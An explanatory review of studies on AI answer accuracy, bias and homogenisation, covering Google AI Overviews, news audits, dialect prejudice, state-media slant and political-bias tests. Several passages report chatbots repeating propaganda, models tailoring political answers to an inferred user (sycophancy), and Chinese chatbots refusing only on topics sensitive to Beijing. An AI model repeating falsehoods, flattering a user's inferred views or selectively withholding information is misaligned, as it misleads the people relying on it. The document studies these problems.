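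The researchers used a language model to split the Overviews into 98,020 individual claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages. In this comparison, 11.0% of the claims were unsupported. Most of these, about 7% of all claims, did not appear on any cited page. For example, one Overview named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of its sources mentioned AXS. For the other 4.1%, a cited page contradicted the claim or the cited pages disagreed with one another. One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to a page it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

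An ungrounded claim may still be true (AXS may well sell Coachella tickets), so the 11.0% is not an error rate. It may also overstate the share of claims that lack support, because the researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Xu and colleagues treat 5.3% as a minimum, but the true figure could be lower. For weather and school closures, Google often takes live values from a data feed, and the cited page may have changed by the time the researchers' software read it. In the category dominated by weather searches, the grader found support for only 48% of claims, which the researchers attribute to their method. The method could also account for some of the claims counted in the 5.3%.

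The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*, using questions from SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. It ran the test in late 2025 and again in early 2026, after Google had moved Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of Overviews with the right answer rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of right answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%.

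Overviews were sometimes wrong even when they found the right page. One found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but said there was no record of his induction.

Comparing the two studies' results removes much of their apparently large disagreement about how often Overviews go beyond their sources.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi, second round |
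|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending searches | SimpleQA questions |
| Evidence that could support a claim | Full text of the cited pages | Passages that Google's links pointed to |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 58% | 56% of those with the right answer |

The studies nearly agree on the last measure. The average Overview in the first study contained about 13 claims, so even a low rate of unsupported claims affects more than half of all Overviews. The rates per claim probably differ in large part because the studies accepted different evidence. If the support for a claim was in the paragraph after the one Google linked to, Oumi's grader would have marked the claim as unsupported. Oumi acknowledges that Google's system may use more of a page than the passage it links to.

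A Google spokesperson called the Oumi study flawed, saying that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection is fair. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one model had failed in a preliminary test, so ordinary searches should produce fewer errors. Oumi replied to the first objection that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version are within about three percentage points of each other. But a difference of three points is large relative to the study's error rate, which was nine percent.

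A change in how Google selects the linked passages might explain why support got worse while accuracy improved. Neither objection explains this, because Oumi compared the two versions on the same questions.

### Which sites the summaries cite

Xu and colleagues also compared the sites cited in Overviews with the ordinary results on the same page. They used a credibility score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.0, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.65 for the ordinary first-page results. Social media, forums and video sites accounted for 14% of the Overviews' links but 41% of the ordinary ones.

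Nearly 30% of the cited domains did not appear among the first-page results. Links to these sites had an average score of 0.76, so the sites were not obscure or dubious.

The result contradicts an earlier study by Sinan Aral and colleagues, who found that Overviews cited less credible sites than traditional search. Xu and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's measure, which sorted sites into broad categories, was too coarse. But the two studies also used different searches at different times, so both could be right. The newer comparison is incomplete because only 60% of the Overviews' links and 52% of the ordinary links had a credibility score. Xu and colleagues assume that most of the unscored sites were poor, but these include nfl.com, which is a good source on American football.

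The choice of searches affects which sites turn up. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in Oumi's test, but Reddit provided less than 1% of the links in the trending searches.

The credibility of an Overview's sources had almost no correlation (0.045) with the share of its claims that those sources supported. Google could therefore improve its choice of sources further without making its summaries more faithful to them.

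### Answers about the news

The best-known audit of AI assistants' answers about news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one "significant issue" in 45% of the 2,709 answers to the 30 questions that all the broadcasters used.

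The 45% includes answers with poor sourcing or too little context, as well as inaccurate ones. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included missing links and links that did not support the text. The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and too little context in 14%. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly over sourcing. The other three assistants together had a rate of about 34%.

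When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer had several of these faults. Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information.

Each prompt told the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people would think to do and which made sourcing harder than usual. The questions also varied in difficulty. Apart from sourcing, the journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The second question calls for judgement, and journalists may reasonably disagree about what a good answer should include. Broadcasters also have a stake in the result because they want more control over how AI companies use their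 work.

The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier, and the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between its own two rounds. The international study tested assistants from May and June 2025, so its figures are a poor guide to current products. The broadcasters have no newer figures, however. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still using the study's figures at a United Nations event in July 2026.

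More recent figures come from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit of 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to questions on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and everyday consumer matters. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed because of a factual error, a political slant or a poor choice of source. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error, so most of the failures must have involved only slant or sources.

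A correct answer can still fail because of the sources it cites. When asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited *Global Times*, a tabloid run by the Chinese state. That is an odd source for the question, but citing it doesn't make the answer wrong. Across all topics, 15% of answers cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet.

About 30% of all answers contained a factual error, with rates of 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Many of the errors were small, such as a share price that was off by a few dollars or a market date that was off by a day. Others were more serious. For example, Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to Raúl Grijalva, a member of Congress who had died months earlier. A single error is enough to fail an answer, so a long answer full of figures is more likely to fail than a short one, which could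 explain part of the difference between the chatbots.

Claude also had the best average score for the quality of its sources. This fits the pattern in Google's Overviews, where credible sources did not guarantee that the claims were faithful to them.

In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported tests in which it asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, both before and after it published articles about them. Several models gave misinformation even after the correction was available, a problem that retrieval ought to solve. Full Fact had picked stories that were already misleading people, so the tests show that such failures happen, but not how often they happen with ordinary questions.

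Full Fact has since begun a more systematic test, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. The models answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive political questions. Their errors were less dramatic, such as presenting old policies as current or applying rules from one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations. Some answers also changed from day to day, which a test run on a single day would miss.

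### Known falsehoods and the comparison with search

Another way to test assistants is to start from a false story and see whether they repeat it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has done this with ten leading chatbots since 2024. After the first year of audits, NewsGuard (2025) reported that the share of responses spreading false claims had nearly doubled, from 18% to 35%. A broader failure rate, which also counts refusals, fell from 49% to 35%, so refusals fell from 31% to zero.

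| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Refused to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots spread more falsehoods and also corrected more of them, because they had stopped refusing to answer. If nothing else changed, the 31% of prompts they used to refuse would have split into 17% answered falsely and 14% answered correctly, so slightly more than half of those answers would have been false. That would mean the chatbots had previously refused the prompts on which they were least reliable. This estimate is rough, because both the chatbots and the false claims changed during the year.

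Whether users were better off depends on how much worse a false answer is than a refusal. If a correct answer earns one point and a false answer loses one, the score falls slightly, from 33 to 30. If a false answer loses three points, the score falls from −3 to −40.

The 35% figure also overstates what an ordinary user would see. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says the prompts imitate three kinds of user: innocent people, people asking leading questions to support a view they already hold, and propagandists who want the chatbot to write for them. A chatbot that complies with a propagandist has failed without misleading the person who asked.

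Some of the false claims would have been hard for anyone to recognise. One, described by Euronews, was that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. It came from a forged news report with an AI-generated recording of his voice. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to a pro-Russian network of websites. Results varied widely between products, with Claude repeating false claims in 10% of cases and Inflection's chatbot in 57%, according to The Decoder.

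NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes an experiment that checked whether people would have done better with an ordinary search, which none of these figures measure. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, like "did this happen?", and the other assumed the story was true, like "why did this happen?". They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines: Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

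The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six challenged the question, as did Google's AI Overview. NPR did not count muddled answers as corrections. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did Meta AI mention that it had found no official confirmation.

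For the comparison with search, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot or AI summary failed if it did not challenge the false story at any point. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search results, and AI summaries failed more often.

Search engines pass if the page has one good link, even near the bottom, though the reader still has to find and open it. This lenient rule makes the chatbots' advantage more convincing. But the search results included those from Yandex, a Russian engine, which could have made ordinary search look worse on Russian stories. With only 15 stories, small differences could also be due to chance.

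The AI summaries did not all perform equally poorly. Google's Overviews corrected the false stories most of the time, Bing's summaries usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on very few answers.

The available sources also seem to affect how often AI assistants are wrong. Claude cited outlets aligned with the states behind the stories more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give false information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Ordinary search results depend on the same supply of pages, and NPR found that AI answers and search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at mostly similar rates.

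### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

These results can't be averaged meaningfully because none of the tests reflects what people ask. NewsGuard chooses stories because they are false, and OpenAI chose the SimpleQA questions because a model had got them wrong. Google also objected that NPR's questions were rare. The study of trending searches comes closer to ordinary use, but more than half of its searches were about sport. Only the companies that run the assistants and search engines could weight the results properly, because they have the records of what people type.

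The unit of counting makes an equally large difference. If an answer gets the requested fact right but adds nine other claims, one of them false, the error rate is 10% when each claim is counted separately and 100% when any error fails the whole answer. Oumi's accuracy figure would include no error for this answer, because it covers only the requested fact.

The graders also make mistakes. Xu and colleagues had people check 100 of their AI grader's verdicts, and the people agreed with 98. Forum AI's graders matched its experts' consensus 86% of the time. The remaining 14% is larger than the share of ChatGPT's answers in which the graders found a factual error, which was 9%. Some of those errors may not be real, and the graders may have missed others. Random grading mistakes can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 9% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude, but smaller gaps are weak evidence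 of a difference in accuracy.

The products also change faster than researchers can publish. Google can give different Overviews for the same search within seconds, and it replaced the underlying model between Oumi's two rounds. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its own responses. If NPR ran the same 30 questions again, the results would probably improve even if the products were no better at answering other questions.

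## Harmful bias: whose facts and viewpoints are distorted

An average error rate doesn't show who the errors affect. Harmful bias, which puts some groups, languages or viewpoints at a disadvantage, takes four main forms: stereotyped portrayal, unequal output quality, unequal treatment in decisions, and political slant.

A stereotyped portrayal gives people the traits that a stereotype assigns to their group. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations. When the prompt gave a woman's name, the applicant was on average 1.6 years younger and had almost a year less experience than when it gave a man's name. The researchers had matched the names for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age.

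Unequal quality means a system works worse in some languages or dialects than in others. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models label the sentiment of posts. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of posts got a different label in African American English than in Standard American English. These figures cover only posts that got the same label in both of their African American English versions, so poor translation probably explains little of the difference.

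A model can treat people unequally when it helps to make decisions about them. Guilbeault and colleagues also had ChatGPT score the résumés it had written. The scores rose with the applicant's age, and they rose faster for men than for women, by about 0.04 points out of 100 per year. Over a 30-year difference in age, the extra rise for men is little more than one point, which matters mainly if a recruiter reads only the top-ranked applications.

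A model has a political slant when it favours one side of a political question. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other.

Unequal quality directly makes information less reliable. If two posts mean the same thing but a model labels one positive and the other negative, at least one label is wrong. Unequal treatment in decisions is mainly a fairness problem, because an unfair résumé score harms the applicant without misinforming the public. It becomes an information problem when researchers use a model's judgements as data. Stereotypes and slant can mislead without stating anything false. An invented résumé describes no real person, but thousands of them together imply that women in a given job are younger than men. A slanted answer can mislead by presenting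 opinion as fact or leaving out what the other side would say.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

People rarely tell a chatbot their race, but their writing may suggest it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, prompts that never mentioned race but contained text in either African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") or Standard American English ("I am so happy when I wake up"). Then they compared the probabilities the models assigned to various descriptions of the writer.

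When the researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "brilliant" and "intelligent". Its top adjectives for writers of African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For a convicted murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

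These trials measure the strength of an association and don't predict verdicts, since no court decides a case on a single tweet. The percentages combine translated pairs with unrelated tweets, whose topics may differ, although Hofmann and colleagues found consistent results for both. They also checked whether a general bias against non-standard English could explain the pattern, and concluded that it could not.

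The training text is probably part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major datasets, and Hofmann and colleagues point out that some of the African American English on the web is parody.

Training on human ratings seems to have hidden the prejudice more than it reduced it. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05, while for writers of African American English it changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03. The models may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. Still, raters would plausibly mark down an insult to a named group and miss a prejudice that shows only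 when someone compares two dialects. Raters' preferences may also add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that reward models, which learn from human ratings and then score answers during post-training, often give lower scores to text in African American English and are about 4% less accurate on it.

Later tests suggest that developers have corrected the bias auditors usually look for. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. When only the name in a biography changed, all 19 rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, the reverse of what studies of human employers find. But all 19 rated the writer of African American English as less hireable when only the dialect changed, by 30 percentage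 points on average.

The largest gap, 77 points, was on whether the text sounded professional. Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for that penalty, but many people use "professional" to mean something close to standard English, so the gap may partly reflect the meaning of the word. The results for hireability and toxicity are harder to explain this way. Eighteen models rated the same message as toxic more often when it was written in African American English. But the dialect test used only 35 pairs of texts, and Törnberg constructed them from a list of grammatical features, so they may contain more of those features than people's everyday writing does.

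Dialect bias may be stronger than these tests show when an employer uses a model to compare applicants. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects grew when the models saw both tweets together, and labelling the dialects widened it further. Rating a labelled tweet is a different task from describing African Americans, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the flattering adjectives that Hofmann and colleagues got when they mentioned race. Further training to give both versions of a tweet the same score helped with some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but it did not help consistently when the model compared them.

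### From state media to a chatbot's answer

These dialect tests do not involve retrieval, because the researchers supply the text. Bias in favour of China's government can enter through the training text, post-training and retrieval, although the evidence on post-training is limited.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models, for passages that overlapped with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. For some political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train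 on most of the copied text.

Commercial models have probably trained on such text too. Given the first ten words of phrases typical of state media, models from OpenAI and Anthropic correctly completed 3% to almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

To test whether state-scripted text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy. The researchers warn in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based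 LLMs* that recently added text has more influence on a model, so the experiment may overstate the effect of the same text in ordinary training.

Waight and colleagues put each retrained model through standard post-training in English before testing it, and the slant remained. Ratings of English answers may do little to correct what a model writes in Chinese. Companies don't disclose enough about how they train commercial models for outsiders to know how much raters increase or reduce the slant.

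The slant appears in commercial products. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one asked in Chinese and the other in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. The researchers then extended the tests to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. A repeat of the tests with GPT-5.5 and other current models gave the same result.

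This evidence shows a difference between languages, but not which answer is closer to the truth. Chinese writers may be kinder to China than English-speaking writers even without state control, and English text may be harsher than the facts justify. The comparison across countries therefore matters because it links the difference to press freedom. That link also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. It is still a correlation, though, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways.

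Retrieval can add false claims to this favourable tone. In the NewsGuard audit *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English. One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of the petition when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. In NPR's English-language test of foreign propaganda, ChatGPT traced the petition figures to Chinese state media.

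Each chatbot gave only 20 answers in each language, so the results for individual chatbots are uncertain. Meta AI's rate was 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three answers. Three of the 11 chatbots did worse in English. The gap between languages was also smaller for claims about Taiwan (38% against 33%) than for claims about the West (25% against 15%), perhaps because English-language media also report little on Taiwanese politics. Lin and Blachez attribute the overall gap to the sources available in each language. The chatbots' citations support this explanation, but the audit can't show how much of an answer came from sources the chatbot found and how much from its training.

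Chinese chatbots more often distort information by refusing to answer. Another NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found that seven of them failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots. The Chinese chatbots failed mainly because they declined to answer on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, so the 53% is not a rate of false answers and shouldn't be compared with the 33% above. If a chatbot refuses to answer only on subjects that embarrass one government, its users still lose the information that government would like to suppress.

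### What unbiased output would match

Anyone who calls an output skewed has to say what baseline they are comparing it with, which could be the world as it is, the training data, or an ideal of how the world should be. NIST avoids the dispute over baselines by focusing on cases where someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI, but that is little help in judging whether an image is skewed.

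Suppose 10% of chief executives are women, but women appear in only 5% of the photographs of chief executives used to train an image generator. If 5% of the generator's pictures of chief executives show women, it matches its training data but understates the real share of women in the job. If 10% do, it matches reality but keeps presenting the job as a man's. If 50% do, it meets an ideal of equality but misleads anyone who treats the pictures as evidence of who runs companies. A generator that always drew the most likely person would show no women, which fails all three standards.

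The training data is the weakest of these standards. Comparing a model's output with it can help locate the source of a fault, but a match doesn't excuse the fault. Guilbeault and colleagues found that women looked younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. A model that reproduced those images accurately would be wrong about the workforce, just as a model faithful to CulturaX would repeat Chinese state media.

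Matching the real world is a better standard, but the data needed to check it may not exist. The US census has no figures on age and sex together for each occupation, so Guilbeault and colleagues had to compare whole industries.

An ideal of diversity can also be the wrong standard when a request has a specific historical setting. In 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to create pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate images, such as non-white soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people, and it did so even in historical settings that had no such range. A picture of a German soldier in 1943 should match the historical record. But a request for "a chief executive" leaves the person's sex open, so a picture of either a man or a woman is accurate. For open requests it is reasonable to want some variety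 across many pictures, but how much is a value judgement that cannot be made from data alone.

Some outputs are faulty under any of these standards. According to NIST, image generators have trouble producing pictures that go against a stereotype even when the user explicitly asks for them. If a user asks for a female chief executive and gets a picture of a man, the output fails the request whatever proportion of chief executives are women.

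The standard is clearer for decisions about individuals. The same content should get the same judgement. The dialect tests use this standard, so they don't need census data. The preference for applicants with Black names in Törnberg's test is also a bias by this standard, although people who want AI to offset discrimination elsewhere may welcome it.

### Measuring political slant

There is no benchmark like a census for a neutral political answer, and Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. One approach is to ask readers, as the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did in 2025. They had more than 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived most of the models as left-leaning. This is good evidence of how the public sees the answers, but readers can perceive a slant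 in an accurate statement they dislike.

The laboratories' own tests show milder bias, and they appeared under political pressure. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 executive order against the government's use of "woke" AI, and Fortune (2025) connects Anthropic's test to the same campaign.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model grades the answers for faults such as giving its own political opinion, covering one side more fully, or amplifying the user's anger. On a scale where zero is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged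 conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses that have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, up to 10% of the political responses could be biased without exceeding the estimate. OpenAI left web search out of the test too, so its results don't cover bias from the sources a search finds.

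To measure symmetry instead, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Anthropic's own two models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% for the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6.

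The differences among the top scores mean little, because human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar evaluation. Claude and Grok also ran with their developers' standing instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably affect the scores. The choice of grader matters too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the results for Llama 4 changed most when GPT-5 did the grading. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

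These tests and the public's ratings measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when asked for an opinion. Symmetry also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the evidence strongly favours one side, two equally persuasive essays give a reader a false impression of balance, unless the model also explains which side the evidence supports.

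Another common method is to give models political questionnaires designed for people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models, and all six leaned left on three questionnaires. But the answers shifted considerably when the prompt identified the user as a conservative Republican. The paper compares this shift to how people's survey answers vary with who interviews them. On this view, part of the measured slant comes from the model adapting its answers to the kind of person it infers would ask such questions.

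*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also questions the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire that places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian axes. It proposes that running the test once gives unreliable coordinates, and that very small models may score near the centre because they barely respond to the content of the questions. A model that answered at random would also score near the centre and so look moderate.

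These objections weaken any claim that a model has one fixed ideology, but a user who reveals nothing about their politics still gets the default answers, which leaned left on all three questionnaires. A model that adjusts to its user isn't neutral either, since it may give a conservative and a liberal different accounts of the same issue.

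## Homogenisation: when many answers become the same answer

A slanted answer does more damage if everyone gets it, but whether sameness is itself a fault depends on the question and on how the answers are alike. Anyone who asks at what temperature water boils at sea level should be told 100 °C, whichever model they ask and however often.

A single model may give the same answer repeatedly. People want that consistency from a reference work, but not when they need a name for a shop, because thousands of others may be asking for the same help. Different models may also give the same answer. They should if the question has one right answer, but a second model's answer adds little if both were trained on much the same text. People who write with a model may start to write alike, which helps readers if it makes reports clear and conventional, but bores them if they keep getting the same short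 story. Models may also make the same mistakes, which is never desirable because the answers are wrong and their agreement makes them look right.

Some loss of variety is an improvement. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) points out that training a model to be more accurate and less toxic also reduces the range of its answers. How varied those answers are also depends on what one counts as variety. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) notes that a model can use a wide vocabulary and still say essentially the same thing each time. The repeated answer can also be a stereotype. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, the nurse was by default a woman in a relationship with a man.

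Measuring homogenisation requires a way to count variation and a baseline for comparison. The best-known study of the subject had problems with the comparison.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" dispute

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot, such as requests for a motto or a product description. They had each of 25 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times, at settings that allow a lot of randomness. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers and gives similar lists to texts with similar content. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

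When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to sell a phone case. In the study's best-known example, the models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers formed two groups when plotted, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

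Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly with answers that Jiang's team had shared with them. The two groups came from a plot that reduces each embedding to two dimensions, and in the new team's own data such plots kept only 25% to 41% of the variation. The team then had a language model record what each of 2,150 metaphors from the original project compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The original description of two groups was therefore wrong, but one dominant image with many rare ones is hardly more varied. Time was also a favourable example for the original claim, since it was among the least varied of the 12 topics that the team tried.

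The comparison with unrelated requests is a bigger problem. An answer about an invented religion and an answer about oxygen in the air share no topic or vocabulary, so their similarity score is near 0.1. Two metaphors about time share their subject, their length and many of their words even when the ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of all same-request pairs scored above 0.8. That share is two to three times as high, so an effect remains, but it is much smaller than the gap between 0.1 and 0.8 suggested.

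Neither team could say how similar people's answers to these requests would be. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and the models may have learned the comparison from human writing. Schaeffer and colleagues paid people for answers to three of the prompts, but discarded the data because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

The two teams also drew different conclusions about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried a method of picking tokens that was designed to increase variety, but the answers stayed similar. In the version of their paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote, Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers needed to change how they train models, though another version calls training one part of a broader approach. Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the request, for example by telling the model that it was a poet who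 avoids clichés. All five rewordings raised the variety of the embeddings. Under the two strongest, the most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and about twice as many answers as before fitted no single idea. Rewording the prompt therefore makes the answers more varied, but it may not produce many new ideas.

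Text length can also distort similarity scores. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and compared them using an embedding model that had not been trained to judge similarity. The average score rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words. That rise is eight times as large as a convergence among conservative Reddit users that Liu had reported in an earlier study. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of equal length, 81% of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals remained.

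This is a serious problem for studies that follow writing over time, because the length of people's comments changes for many reasons. It is less serious for *Artificial Hivemind*, which compared answers from a single period and used a more suitable embedding model. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies and rated none with both of these features as at risk.

### A test without embeddings

Another way to avoid these problems is to ask for a single word and count exact matches. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer 95% of the tools. When asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of the answers.

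Parikh also compared the models with American students, who had listed examples for 20 of the same categories in an older survey, using the first example each student gave. The most common answer in each category made up an average of 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models'. Oak was the first tree for 31% of students. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of them, but models gave it in only 3 of 828 answers. Countries were an exception, because two-thirds of the students named the United States while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

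The comparison isn't exact, because the students wrote lists and the models gave one answer. But the students came from one country and one age group, so a broader sample of people would probably have varied more. This makes the census the best evidence that models agree more than people do when many answers are equally good. The effect is probably real for longer texts too, but its size is much less certain.

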